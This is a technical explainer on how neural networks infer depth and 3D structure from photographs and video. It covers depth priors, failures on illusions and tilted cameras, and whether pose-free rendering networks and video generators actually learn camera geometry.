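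Agreement between samples is harder to interpret than disagreement. In another of Haider and Rosenbaum's tests, 5% of the pixels in one colour photograph were enough to make the samples very similar. They suggest that this may be enough for accurate 3D prediction. But a single photograph doesn't record depth, so the agreement about shape must come mostly from what the model learned about similar objects. That may give the right shape for an ordinary object, but if the object is unusual, all the samples could agree on an ordinary shape that is wrong.

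Members of an ensemble also share a prior, even if they were trained on no other scene. They usually have the same architecture, camera poses and starting points. Zhang, Li and colleagues noticed that Gaussian splatting trained on three photographs of a DTU object renders black wherever no training photograph shows the scene. Two such fields therefore agree in these areas, although both are wrong. Agreement is even weaker evidence of accuracy when a method like CoR-GS penalises disagreement between its two fields during training.

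Repeated runs can also agree closely on a poor result. *Mind the Gap* (2026) argues that standard tests mostly measure how well a model fills in views near the camera's path. It compared scores under two test conditions on ten real scenes. The scores differed by 5.84 dB on average, and this difference varied by only 0.15 dB between seeds. The variation between seeds therefore greatly understated how much the score could drop.

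Changing more than the seed is a stronger check. When Shivakumara and colleagues trained on a quarter of the photographs of a tree stump, adding starting points raised the score on held-out views from 17.75 to 21.61 dB, with the same photographs and training settings. An ensemble that varies only the seed keeps the starting points fixed, so it cannot measure how much the result depends on them.

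## How can a network judge depth from one or a few photographs?

A depth network takes a single photograph and returns a distance for every pixel. The photograph alone doesn't determine these distances, so the missing information comes from other scenes in the network's training data. Cars, doors and people come in typical sizes and usually stand on the ground, and a network that has learned this can rule out most of the scenes that would fit the photograph.

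In Bayes' rule, the photograph I contributes the likelihood (how probable the picture is if the depths are Z), and the other scenes contribute the prior:

p(Z | I) ∝ p(I | Z) p(Z)

Most depth networks calculate neither. They learn to go straight from photograph to depth, and the prior is implicit in their training examples.

### Why a network may answer with an average

Suppose a photograph shows a post against a blank sky, with no ground in view. It may be a 1 m post 5 m away or a 2 m post 10 m away. Both would produce the same picture, so their likelihoods are equal and only the prior can make one more probable than the other. If 80% of the training pictures that look like this show the nearer post, the nearer post has probability 0.8 and the farther one 0.2.

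A network trained on squared error has to give one depth a, and its expected error is

0.8(a − 5)² + 0.2(a − 10)²

The expected squared error is smallest at the average, a = 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 m, where it equals 4. It would be 5 for a prediction of 5 m and 20 for a prediction of 10 m. The network therefore learns to predict 6 m, although no post in its training data stood at that distance. Training on absolute error would make it predict 5 m every time, which is correct for most posts but wrong for all the far ones.

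A generative model draws a sample from the possible depths. If it has learned the probabilities correctly, it returns 5 m in 80% of its draws and 10 m in the rest. Each draw is then a scene that could exist, though it may not be the one in the photograph. Marigold, a depth network adapted from the image generator Stable Diffusion, samples depths this way.

Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* that training on squared or absolute error also often blurs the places where depth jumps, such as the outlines of objects. If a pixel on the post's outline is equally likely to belong to the post at 5 m or to a wall at 50 m, the average, 27.5 m, minimises the expected squared error, but it puts the pixel in mid-air. Absolute error doesn't prevent this, because every depth between 5 m and 50 m has the same expected error.

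### Where the training depths come from

Some training pictures come with measured depths. Depth cameras work well indoors at short range, but they leave gaps or errors at windows and mirrors. Laser scanners reach further but measure fewer points. In KITTI, a widely used collection of driving scenes, the scanner measures depth for only about 5% of the pixels.

Video can replace depth measurements in training. The network predicts a depth for each pixel of one frame, and the program uses the camera's movement (which a network can also learn to estimate) to calculate where that pixel should appear in the next frame. The photometric loss then compares the colours at the two positions. A single view of each object would not be enough, because a network trained that way produces shapes that fit that view but look wrong from other directions, as *Learning View Priors for Single-view 3D Reconstruction*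 (2018) shows.

The comparison assumes that nothing in the scene moves. Suppose the camera drives forward by a distance d between two frames. A stationary point at depth Z and image position x then moves to

x′ = xZ/(Z − d)

With d = 1 m, a point 20 m away moves 5.3% further from the centre of the picture. If a car 20 m ahead drives at the camera's speed, its distance stays the same, so x′ = x. The formula gives this result only at infinite depth. Because Z/(Z − 1) gets closer to 1 as Z grows, the photometric loss keeps falling as the network predicts a greater depth for the car.

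Other speeds cause milder errors. If the true distance to the car shrinks by r between the frames, the best-fitting depth is Zd/r. A car travelling at half the camera's speed has r = 0.5 m and appears 40 m away. An oncoming car at the camera's speed has r = 2 m and appears 10 m away.

A trained network won't necessarily put every car at infinity. Its training images also include parked cars, for which the loss is lower at the right depth, and one photograph may not show whether a car is moving. A program can leave out pixels that look the same in both frames, which removes a car that keeps pace with the camera but not one moving at half the camera's speed. Taking both pictures at the same instant with two side-by-side cameras avoids the problem altogether.

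Computer-generated scenes provide an exact depth for every pixel, including those that show glass. Hypersim, for example, has 77,400 images of 461 indoor scenes. But such scenes are less realistic and less varied than real ones. *MonoRelief V2* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) recovers the depth of carved reliefs from single pictures. The team's earlier system was trained only on synthetic images and had an average depth error of 21.8%. The new one was also trained on 800 real reliefs and had an error of 14.0%, but the team also redesigned the method, so the real data may not account for all of the improvement.

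Their system also learned from about 15,000 pictures made by an image generator. Depth Anything V2, a widely used single-image network, helped supply the depth labels for these pictures. Its distortions carried over into the labels, so a network trained on them can learn the same mistaken prior.

### Which cues does a network learn?

A photograph contains many hints about depth. Near objects hide far ones, parallel lines converge, and textures look finer and familiar objects look smaller with distance. A low error score doesn't show which of these hints a network uses.

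Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, investigated this for MonoDepth, a network trained on pairs of pictures from KITTI. Two cues seemed likely to help with cars:

Z = fH/h (apparent size)

Z = fY/y (vertical position)

Here H is the car's real height and h is its height in the picture. Y is the camera's height above the road, and y is the distance in the picture from the horizon down to where the car meets the road. With a 50 mm lens 1.5 m above a flat road, a car 1.5 m tall and 20 m away has h = y = 3.75 mm, so both formulas give 20 m.

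In real pictures the two cues nearly always agree, so van Dijk and de Croon cut out cars and pasted them into other street scenes. They varied the simulated distance from one to three times the original in three ways:

1. When both size and position changed, the network's estimates stayed close to the right distance.
2. When only position changed, the network still followed the distance, but it overestimated slightly and its answers varied more.
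3. When only size changed, the estimated distance did not change at all.

MonoDepth therefore relied mainly on where a car met the road, which gives the right distance only if the network accounts for the camera's tilt. When van Dijk and de Croon imitated a tilt by cropping the pictures higher or lower, the horizon in the predicted depths moved only 0.71 times as far as it should have. For the natural variation in the KITTI pictures, the ratio was 0.60. For the car above, a tilt of 1° shifts the picture by about 0.87 mm. If the network misses 29% of that shift, the error is 0.25 mm, which changes the estimated distance from 20 m to about 18.7 m or 21.4 m, depending on the direction of the tilt.

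The same rule explains some odd failures. When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road, the network missed both, and its depth map showed only flat road. After they added a dark shadow underneath, like the one under most cars, the network detected both, though it detected the fridge only up to the gap between its doors. Removing the middle of a car hardly changed the depth map, but removing the car's bottom edge left two thin objects where its sides had been. These results come from one network and one set of pictures taken by a camera fixed to a car, where vertical position is an unusually reliable cue.

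### Recognition in place of reconstruction

Some networks go further and predict an object's whole shape from one picture, including the back. Tatarchenko, Richter and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Single-view 3D Reconstruction Networks Learn?*, asked whether such networks work out the shape or just recognise the object. They used computer models from 55 classes in the ShapeNet collection, with 70% of each class for training and 20% for testing, and compared three leading networks with two methods that could only recognise:

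- Clustering sorted the training shapes into 500 groups. A classifier chose a group for each picture, and the method returned the group's average shape.
- Retrieval returned the training shape that seemed most similar to the object in the picture.

The score was again the overlap in volume between the predicted and true shapes, where 1 is a perfect match. Retrieval had the highest average score and was best in 30 of the 55 classes. Clustering beat two of the three networks. For one motorcycle, the networks scored 0.38, 0.46 and 0.47, clustering scored 0.46, and retrieval scored 0.57. In most classes, the networks' scores were not statistically distinguishable from those of the recognition methods.

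Similar scores show that the test could not distinguish reconstruction from recognition, though they don't prove that the networks worked in the same way. ShapeNet's training set usually contained a shape very similar to the test shape. ShapeNet also stored every object in a class facing the same way, and when Tatarchenko and colleagues instead required shapes in the orientation seen by the camera, retrieval lost its clear lead.

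The scores were also low in absolute terms. Half of the retrieval method's answers scored below 0.43, a level at which two shapes can differ considerably. In the clustering method, averaging often erased the thin legs of chairs and tables, because the legs were in a different place on each piece of furniture in the group.

### Tilted cameras and unusual lenses

Newer networks have trained on far more varied pictures than MonoDepth, but they still depend on what is typical of their training pictures. Rolling a camera about its line of sight turns the picture without changing the depth of any point, so a network should return the same depths, turned by the same angle. *Breaking the Horizontal Prior* (Tang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five collections of pictures, measuring the average error as a percentage of the true depth.

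| Network | Upright | Roll up to 15° | Roll up to 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | 9.6% | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| Marigold | 13.0% | 14.6% | 20.0% |

Tang and colleagues blame the training data, because people usually hold cameras level. Most of the 20,000 photographs they sampled were nearly level. In support of this explanation, training on rotated pictures reduced the error of their own baseline network from 13.5% to 11.9% for rolls up to 90°, though it raised the error on upright pictures from 10.0% to 10.4%. Another version also learned to answer questions that don't depend on rotation, such as whether one object hides another or which object casts a shadow. Its errors were 9.9% on upright pictures and 10.6% for rolls up to 90°.

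An unusual lens can cause errors in a network's estimates of distance in metres. A car 20 m away that is 3.75 mm tall in a picture from a 50 mm lens is 7.5 mm tall in one from a 100 mm lens. A network that assumes a 50 mm lens will place the car in the second picture at 10 m. According to Liu and colleagues, many early networks assumed a fixed focal length or a narrow range of them. Newer ones take the camera's parameters as an extra input or first convert each picture to match a standard camera. Other networks avoid the problem by predicting only relative depth, leaving the scale and sometimes an added constant unknown.

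### Paintings that look like holes

A mural of a corridor and a real corridor can produce the same photograph. Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025), in *The 3D Mirage*, collected 468 pictures of street art, murals and advertisements that create such illusions on flat or gently curved surfaces. They gave each network the full picture and a crop around the illusion. In one road scene, Depth Anything V2 correctly predicted a flat road from the full picture but predicted a nonexistent obstacle from the crop. All the leading networks they tested predicted false relief on some of the surfaces.

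Some of these errors are unavoidable. A crop that contains only the painting may have the same pixels as a photograph of a real hole, and then no method can tell from the crop which one it shows. The network predicted the scene that its training made more likely, which is how a prior should resolve such an ambiguity. We can learn more from the errors in full pictures, because the surroundings often show where the real surface is.

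Nguyen and colleagues measured the sharpest bends in the predicted depths inside each painted area. The large version of Depth Anything V2 scored 995. They trained a small add-on with a penalty for bends in these areas, and the score fell to 59 on pictures not used in training. In ordinary photographs, the adapted network still ordered 96.1% of pairs of points correctly by depth, compared with 97.1% for a version trained without the penalty.

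The repair replaces one prior with another by teaching the network that certain patterns usually lie on flat surfaces. That assumption may be wrong for an actual hole. Nguyen and colleagues did not test potholes, kerbs or speed bumps, where mistaking a real shape for a flat surface would be dangerous.

### Cameras and points in one pass

A second photograph taken from a different position can help distinguish a real corridor from one painted on a flat wall. Suppose the wall is 3 m away and the painted corridor seems to end at 10 m. If the photographer steps 10 cm to the side with a 50 mm lens, every part of the mural shifts in the image by 50 × 0.1/3 ≈ 1.7 mm. The end of a real corridor would shift by only 0.5 mm. A network given both photographs can detect this difference if it compares them.

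DUSt3R, introduced in 2024, is a network that takes two photographs with no information about the cameras. For each pixel in either picture, it outputs a 3D position in the coordinate system of the first camera. Training compares these positions with the true ones from scanned, reconstructed or computer-generated scenes, after bringing both sets to the same overall scale.

A program can calculate the focal length and camera positions from the predicted 3D points. In the first picture, a pixel at image position x with predicted coordinates X and Z implies a focal length f = xZ/X, and combining many pixels gives a stable estimate. For the second picture, the program searches for the camera pose from which the predicted points would appear at their own pixels. For more than two pictures, DUSt3R processes pairs and then aligns the results. Its successor, MASt3R, adds features trained for matching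 points. VGGT (2025) takes from one to hundreds of pictures and outputs the cameras, depths and points in a single pass.

These networks also output a position for every pixel when matching cannot determine depth, as with two photographs taken by turning the camera on the spot. In that case, the depth must come from the network's prior. When the photographs do constrain depth, a plausible result could come from matching, the prior or both.

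Illusions can separate the effects of matching and picture content, because matching implies a flat surface while the content implies depth. For *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a pair of cameras to photograph paintings, printed pictures and videos playing on screens, and measured the true depths with a laser depth camera. They also tested the networks on Booster, a collection with many glass and shiny objects. The table gives the percentage of pixels whose implied shift between the two photographs was wrong by more than two pixels and, for the illusions, also the percentage wrong by more than five. RAFT-Stereo is a network that matches pixels explicitly.

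| Network | Input | Illusions, over 2 pixels | Illusions, over 5 pixels | Transparent surfaces, over 2 pixels | Other surfaces in Booster, over 2 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | One picture | 61% | 31% | 78% | 47% |
| DUSt3R | Several pictures | 53% | 37% | 73% | 47% |
| VGGT | Several pictures | 53% | 37% | 72% | 32% |
| RAFT-Stereo | Aligned pair | 24% | 3% | 68% | 13% |

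On the illusions, the results of DUSt3R and VGGT were much closer to those of the single-picture network than to those of RAFT-Stereo. Yao and colleagues conclude that both have a "strong monocular bias", meaning that they rely too much on how each picture looks when this conflicts with matching between the pictures.

The results only partly support this. RAFT-Stereo receives pictures already aligned so that matching points lie in the same row, whereas DUSt3R and VGGT must also estimate the camera parameters. A small error in scale can make many shifts wrong. Both models also did worse than RAFT-Stereo on the ordinary surfaces in Booster, so illusions don't explain the whole gap. Photographing the same wall with and without its mural would be a cleaner test.

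Scale matters in this kind of scoring. On the illusions, Depth Pro, a network that predicts depth in metres from a single picture, was off by more than two pixels at 87% of pixels. The figure fell to 45% after Yao and colleagues corrected the output with one scale and one shift, calculated from the true depths. The remaining errors involve the shape of the scene, not just its size.

Explicit matching works poorly on glass, because glass shows whatever is behind it or reflected in it. Yao and colleagues therefore built a system that uses a vision-language model, a network trained on pictures and text, to identify regions containing materials that matching handles poorly. The system relies more on single-picture depth in those regions. It got 57% of pixels wrong on transparent surfaces, compared with 68% for RAFT-Stereo. On the illusions it got 27% wrong, as did the adapted single-picture network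 of Nguyen and colleagues. A network can therefore score well on paintings without any matching, if its prior happens to suit them.

### People and networks on the same pictures

A few studies give people and networks the same depth tasks. Lee, Kotar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of 3D Perception in Visual World Models*, tested which of two points in a picture was judged further away. Their network had learned to predict video frames. To get depth from it, they had it predict how each pixel would move if the camera slid sideways by a distance t. A point at depth Z shifts by ft/Z, where f is the focal length, so a larger predicted shift means a nearer point.

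They report that the network matched human accuracy on upright pictures and did well on flipped ones. Its training data included about a year's worth of internet video and several collections with known camera poses, so it did not learn from ordinary video alone. The test is lenient because it checks only which of two points is closer. A network that flattened every scene to half its depth, like a bas-relief, could get every answer right.

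O'Connell, Bonnen and colleagues (2023), in *Approaching Human 3D Shape Perception with Neurally Mappable Models*, tested shape instead. Each trial showed a picture of an object above two other pictures, one of the same object from another viewpoint and one of a different object of the same kind, such as another chair. Two hundred people picked the matching object in 89% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

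O'Connell and colleagues tested each network by comparing its internal features for the three pictures and counting the closer match as its choice. Fifty networks trained to name the objects in photographs averaged about 70%. A *light field network*, trained to render one view of an object from another, reached 85% or 91%, depending on which of its features they used. This network calculates a colour for each ray and has no explicit surfaces or depths, so the result shows that its features distinguish shapes but doesn't show that an accurate shape could be recovered from them.

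In the hardest of several further sets of trials, the convolutional networks, which made up half of the naming networks, were right only 14% of the time. They scored so far below chance because O'Connell and colleagues had picked trials on which these networks failed. People scored above 83% on every set, and the light field network stayed close to them, so the pictures contained enough information for the naming networks to do better.

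The type of network mattered less than its training. In MIT's *Training Machines to See in 3D*, O'Connell says that standard networks came much closer to human judgements after training on several views of each object. But the light field network was trained on 50 views each of 30,565 other objects from the same 13 categories as the test objects. On categories missing from their training, it and the other networks trained on multiple views did better than chance but matched human judgements much less closely.

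## Does a network that is never told the camera positions discover them?

VGGT learned to estimate camera positions from examples labeled with the correct positions. Ordinary video has no such labels, and calculating them is slow. *RayDer* (Prestel, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that calculating them for 2.7 million clips took about 69,000 hours of graphics-processor time, while training one of the paper's own networks took about 1,200. Several groups have therefore trained networks to render video frames without being given camera positions, hoping that the networks would learn to infer the positions because rendering requires them.

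### Training on image error alone

The program takes several frames from a video of a still scene and chooses some of them as targets. The rest are the context frames. It then trains an encoder and a renderer together:

1. Encode. The encoder looks at the frames, including the targets, and gives each one a short list of numbers, its "pose" code.
2. Render. The renderer receives the context frames and the code of a target frame, but not the target frame itself, and produces a picture.
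3. Compare. The photometric loss on the target frame trains both networks.

The encoder needs the target frame as input to estimate where the camera was. But the code it produces can also carry information about the picture to the renderer, so a good score on a target frame is weaker evidence than a good score on a held-out view.

*RUST* (2022) was an early system of this kind. According to *ERUPT* (2025), RUST's encoder turns one half of the target image into a code of eight numbers, and the renderer has to produce the other half. The code gives only rough control over the camera, since users have to find by trial and error which combinations of numbers shift or turn it.

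In *RayZer*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2025) instead expressed the code as a rigid motion, which is a rotation and a shift. They report that its pictures are about as good as those from methods that receive camera poses, and better when the poses come from structure from motion, which is error-prone. On DL3DV, a collection of varied real scenes, RayZer scored 24.36 dB, while LVSM, a similar network that receives poses, scored 23.69 dB.

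Such scores don't show that the code is a camera pose. Let g be the true pose of a frame. The encoder could output any reversible function of it, z = h(g), and the renderer could learn to undo h. If h is the same for every scene, the choice of h is a harmless convention. But the renderer also receives the context frames, so h can vary with the scene without raising the loss. The same code could then mean a step to the left in one video and a step forward in another. Training never reveals this inconsistency, because it renders each video only with that video's own codes.

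### Two ways to succeed without a viewpoint

The network can encode how to blend the context frames instead of encoding the camera pose. Suppose a camera slides 1 m to the right during a clip, and the renderer has the first and last frames. For a target frame 0.3 m along the path, the code could be 0.3, meaning 30% of the way from the first frame to the last. A renderer that blends frames well can produce the target frame from that code alone. In another clip, where the camera moves 5 m down a corridor, the same code would produce a view 1.5 m further forward. A true pose code would produce a view 0.3 m to the right in both clips.

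RayZer makes this solution easy to find. *WildRayZer* (2026), which extends the system to scenes with moving objects, explains that RayZer attaches each frame's number to the image data it processes. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) identify these frame numbers as a main cause of the blending in *E-RayZer*, which shares several authors with RayZer, and conclude that RayZer relies on both real 3D understanding and interpolation between video frames. Prestel and colleagues similarly found that when a network has many input frames, its codes mostly record time.

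The other way is to copy picture content into the code. A code of 256 numbers can hold a 16-by-16-pixel grey thumbnail of the target frame, which the renderer could use to fill in the picture. RUST makes this harder by hiding half of the target from the encoder, and RayZer does so by limiting the code to a few numbers. Neither restriction prevents blending, which may need only a single number.

### Moving a code to another scene

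Mitchel, Ryu and Sitzmann (2025), in *True Self-Supervised Novel View Synthesis is Transferable*, argue that a pose code must work outside the video it came from. *Transferability* is the property that a camera motion extracted from one video produces the same camera motion when applied to another scene. If the cameras in videos A and B moved in the same way, then

Render(S_B, z_A) ≈ I_B

where S_B is the renderer's information about scene B, z_A are the codes from video A, and I_B are the frames that B's camera recorded. A network that receives true poses meets this condition automatically if it renders B well, because z_A and z_B are then equal. The condition also allows any convention for the code, as long as the convention is the same in every scene.

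Pairs of real videos with identical camera motion are rare, so Mitchel and colleagues devised a test that doesn't need them, which they call *True Pose Similarity*:

1. Extract the codes of the target frames in video A.
2. Use them to render new frames of scene B.
3. Estimate the camera path from A's real frames, and separately from the new frames of B, with VGGT.
4. Compare the two paths.

The comparison covers how far the camera turned between frames and the direction it moved, but not the distance, because the scale of each scene is unknown. The main score, AUC at 20°, combines the errors in both. It is the percentage of frame pairs within an error limit, averaged over all limits up to 20°, so the maximum is 100.

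A renderer could get a perfect score by ignoring scene B and reproducing scene A's frames, so Mitchel and colleagues also inspected the renderings and measured how closely their image statistics matched those of real frames.

### XFactor and the two older systems

Mitchel and colleagues built a network called XFactor that makes both shortcuts harder. At first, its renderer receives only one context image, so it cannot blend several. The encoder compares that image with the target, and the renderer has to predict how the scene would look from the target's camera position.

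To discourage copying, the program makes two copies of each pair of frames. It divides every frame into quarters, keeps two quarters in one copy and the other two in the other, then varies the colours and blurs the images. The encoder extracts the code from the first copy, and the renderer must use it to produce the target frame of the second. A thumbnail of the first copy in the code would show the wrong quarters, but the camera motion is still useful because it is the same in both copies. In a later stage of training, the renderer receives several context frames, but the encoder still compares only two at a time.

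The comparison with RayZer and RUST used four collections of video: DL3DV, RE10K (tours of homes), and MVImgNet and CO3Dv2 (films around single objects). Mitchel and colleagues drew 4,000 pairs of videos from each collection and rendered five target frames per pair. They also trained probes to predict the true camera poses from each network's codes. The table gives AUC at 20° for both tests.

| Collection | XFactor, transfer | RayZer, transfer | RUST, transfer | XFactor, probe | RayZer, probe | RUST, probe |
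|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE10K | 55.2 | 7.6 | 13.8 | 64.5 | 49.8 | 43.7 |
| DL3DV | 57.2 | 5.9 | 10.8 | 76.3 | 55.2 | 48.4 |
| MVImgNet | 53.4 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 65.1 |
| CO3Dv2 | 31.2 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 58.5 | 43.5 | 37.7 |

On MVImgNet, a probe could predict the camera's path fairly well from RayZer's codes, but the same codes produced almost entirely different paths when used in other scenes.

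Measuring rotation alone would have hidden much of this failure. On RE10K, 85.5% of RayZer's transferred rotations were within 20° of the correct one, but only 20.3% of its directions of movement were. The camera turns little between frames in RE10K's home tours, so the rotation can be nearly right even when the code is poor. Mitchel and colleagues trained one encoder without a renderer, with the sole objective of producing similar codes for two masked copies of the same frames. A probe on those codes predicted 99.2% of RE10K rotations to within 20°, but only 2.6% of directions, about the same as the 3% expected from random guessing.

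### Readable codes that the renderer does not use as viewpoints

RayZer and XFactor differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters. Mitchel and colleagues also changed the two-frame version of XFactor one part at a time. These are the scores on RE10K, again as AUC at 20°:

| Version | Transfer | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Two-frame XFactor | 47.2 | 54.8 |
| Without masked copies | 36.8 | 49.8 |
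| Without masked copies, code cut from 256 numbers to 16 | 40.6 | 47.2 |
| Without masked copies, code in the form of a rigid motion | 35.7 | 50.6 |
| With masked copies, extra view for the renderer | 33.1 | 48.0 |
| With masked copies, extra view for encoder and renderer | 7.2 | 47.4 |

In the last version, giving both parts one more view almost eliminated transfer, even though the masked copies were still in use, but lowered the probe score by only 7.4 points. The same thing happened on the other three collections. On DL3DV, for example, the transfer score fell from 44.8 to 6.3, while the probe score fell only from 61.2 to 58.1.

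A high probe score therefore doesn't show that the renderer uses the code as a viewpoint. The probe trains on true poses, so it can learn to convert a code that means something else into a pose. For example, if most cameras in a collection move forward at a similar speed, a probe can convert "30% of the way from the first frame to the last" into a typical forward step, even though the renderer may use that code to blend frames.

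The probe score can also fall more than the transfer score. In another experiment, Mitchel and colleagues sometimes replaced the masked copy with frames from one or two moments later in the video, where the camera motion was similar but not identical. The transfer score on RE10K fell from 47.2 to 41.1, while the probe score fell from 54.8 to 38.8.

Putting the code in the form of a rigid motion did not help either. Compared with the other versions trained without masked copies, the rigid form lowered transfer only from 36.8 to 35.7 on RE10K, but from 39.4 to 26.4 on DL3DV, even though the probe score rose from 51.2 to 56.3. The form of the code does not fix its meaning, because a learned renderer can treat a "shift" of 0.3 as a fraction of the path. This explains why the rigid form might fail to help, but not why it made transfer worse.

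### How far to trust the comparison

Mitchel and colleagues wrote new versions of RayZer and RUST for these tests because neither team had published its source code. The RayZer team confirmed that the new RayZer was faithful to the original. The new RUST differed more from the original. It had no separate scene encoder, and its camera code had 256 numbers instead of eight. Cutting XFactor's camera code to 16 numbers improved transfer slightly, so the original RUST might have done somewhat better than the new version.

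The scores also depend on VGGT. When Mitchel and colleagues compared real videos with lightly distorted copies of themselves, VGGT's estimates gave scores of 74 to 89, not 100. The practical ceiling for XFactor's 55.2 on RE10K is therefore about 81. VGGT may also make scores too high, because it can find a plausible camera path even in pictures that don't fit together as one scene. COLMAP, a standard structure-from-motion program, is stricter. It could process 52% of XFactor's transferred videos on RE10K but only 9% of RayZer's, too few for a reliable score.

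XFactor's images become blurred and warped when the new viewpoint is far from the context frames. LVSM has the same problem even though it receives the true camera poses, so missing poses are probably not the main cause. Both networks tend to average the possible answers when there are several.

### Later systems

To address RayZer's blending, Zhao and colleagues replaced the learned renderer with Gaussian splatting. Their network, E-RayZer, still outputs rigid motions, but a fixed formula now turns them into pictures, so when the network outputs a shift, the picture has to change as it would if the camera had shifted. They also removed the frame numbers. Splatting made training much harder, so they had to start with frames that overlap almost completely and gradually reduce the overlap.

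Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with RayZer and with their own system, *IRIS*. IRIS takes points along each ray of the target view, projects them into the context frames using the predicted cameras, and collects the image features there. A learned network then combines them into a colour. If the predicted cameras are wrong, the features collected for one point come from different objects. The table gives results on DL3DV with the frames in their original order. A pair of cameras counts as correct if the errors in rotation and direction are both within the limit.

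| System | Image score (dB) | Camera pairs within 5° | Camera pairs within 30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayZer | 26.3 | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| IRIS | 25.4 | 60.0% | 91.8% |
| E-RayZer | 21.2 | 65.8% | 90.2% |

RayZer produced the best images but predicted by far the least accurate camera poses. This test uses the predicted poses directly, so it would also penalise a consistent but unusual pose code. The transfer test would not penalise such a code, but RayZer's design failed that test too. When Li and colleagues shuffled the frames, RayZer stopped working, as expected if it relies on frame order, while the other two systems' results changed little. *SplatGuide* (2026) reported a related weakness in RayZer's published version, which produced mosaic-like patterns when given fewer views than in training, even when the input was padded to the training number.

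IRIS's encoder started from Muskie, a network already trained to relate several views of a scene, so IRIS did not learn its cameras from image error alone. When the encoder started from random weights instead, the share of camera pairs estimated to within 5° on shuffled frames fell from 56.3% to 19.7%.

Prestel and colleagues obtained transferable codes without splatting or masked copies. Their network, RayDer, learns to predict a second frame from one, a third from two, and so on, taking the frames in random order. When it has only one input frame, it cannot blend frames, as in the first stage of XFactor. In a test on DL3DV, this training raised the share of transferred rotations within 10° from 70.1% to 84.4%. Predicting the frames in their original order raised it only to 73.6%.

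The largest RayDer came close to XFactor on DL3DV, although RayDer, unlike XFactor, had not trained on that collection. Both got 83% of transferred directions within 20°, compared with 32% for RayZer. XFactor was still ahead within 10°, with 55% against RayDer's 44%. Probe errors and transfer errors both fell as Prestel and colleagues increased the amount of data and the size of the network. They argue that the larger networks were learning real geometry, because better shortcuts would not have improved transfer. The two scores can thus improve together within one design, although they did not when Mitchel and colleagues changed the design.

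RayDer also trains on videos in which people and objects move, so the encoder could store that motion in the pose code too. If a person raises an arm between two frames, no camera movement can account for the change. Prestel and colleagues therefore added a second code for whatever moves. At first the renderer came to depend on this second code, and removing it at test time lowered the image score from 24.0 to 13.4 dB. After they randomly blanked the code during training, removing it lowered the score only from 23.8 to 23.0 dB. The finished network renders the still parts of such scenes from the right viewpoint but blurs the moving parts.

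## Do models trained on video contain a 3D scene?

XFactor and RayDer have a separate code for the camera, so it is clear where to look for the camera's position. Ordinary video generators have no such code. Most of them are diffusion models. In training, a program compresses a real video into a smaller grid of numbers, called its *latent*, and adds noise to it, and the network learns to remove the noise. To make a new video, the network starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps, usually guided by a sentence or a first frame. No term in the training loss measures depth or camera pose.

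### Two ways to continue a film

If nothing in a scene moves, every change in the video comes from the camera. A network that stored the depth of each surface could combine it with six numbers for each camera movement to calculate where every pixel goes and which surfaces hide others. It could use the same depths for the whole video. This compactness is the main reason to expect training on video to favour a 3D representation.

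The network could instead treat the picture as a set of flat patches and keep each one moving at a constant speed. Suppose a camera moves towards a building at 1 m per second, and the image of a window 10 m away is 5 mm from the centre of the picture. By the formula x′ = xZ/(Z − d), the image should be 5.56 mm from the centre after one second, 6.25 mm after two and 10 mm after five. A network that kept the patch moving at its speed over the first second would put it at 6.11 mm after two seconds and 7.78 mm after five. The error grows from 0.14 mm, which few viewers would notice, to 2.2 mm.

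A network could learn better rules for moving patches, for example that they speed up as they spread outwards. But these rules can't bring back a wall that has left the picture, because there is no patch left to move. If the training clips are short and the camera rarely turns back, the loss hardly penalises this failure, so a network that moves patches could fit the training videos almost as well as one that represents a solid scene.

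### A probe for points, depth and pose

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, compared the geometry that probes could read from several kinds of network. Their procedure had three steps:

1. Run the frozen network on a video and record the features of one layer. For a diffusion model, this means adding some noise to the video and running a single denoising step.
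2. Keep the features of four frames, the first frame of the video and three others spaced at least five frames apart.
3. Train a probe to predict, from those features, a 3D position and a depth for every pixel, and the camera pose of each frame relative to the first.

The probe has four blocks, each of which compares positions within a frame and then across frames. VGGT does the same but is much deeper. Huang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each network, using CO3Dv2's videos of objects and DL3DV's videos of larger, cluttered scenes. They held back a tenth of the videos for testing.

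In the table, DINOv2 processes each frame alone. V-JEPA learns from video but doesn't generate it. The next four networks are video generators, and Fast3R was trained directly on 3D positions. Huang and colleagues removed the overall scale before measuring errors, so the errors have no unit. They also multiplied the point errors by 10. The camera score is the AUC from the transfer tests, with limits up to 30° and a maximum score of 100.

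| Network | CO3Dv2 point error | CO3Dv2 depth error | CO3Dv2 camera score | DL3DV point error | DL3DV depth error | DL3DV camera score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.559 | 0.209 | 50.8 | 2.814 | 0.534 | 24.5 |
| V-JEPA | 0.439 | 0.214 | 61.9 | 1.576 | 0.613 | 55.8 |
| CogVideoX | 0.485 | 0.231 | 56.9 | 1.748 | 0.608 | 48.6 |
| Aether | 0.501 | 0.249 | 57.1 | 1.566 | 0.574 | 52.7 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 0.391 | 0.196 | 64.3 | 1.306 | 0.445 | 60.7 |
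| WAN2.1-14B | 0.284 | 0.151 | 73.6 | 1.051 | 0.323 | 66.0 |
| Fast3R | 0.262 | 0.145 | 76.9 | 1.379 | 0.514 | 63.7 |

WAN2.1-14B came close to Fast3R on CO3Dv2 and beat it on DL3DV. Fast3R's training data included CO3Dv2 but not DL3DV, so unfamiliar scenes may partly explain its lower rank on DL3DV. DINOv2's depth estimates on DL3DV were better than those from V-JEPA, CogVideoX and Aether, but its 3D points were by far the worst. Its features help a probe estimate depth within one picture, but not place four pictures in a common coordinate system.

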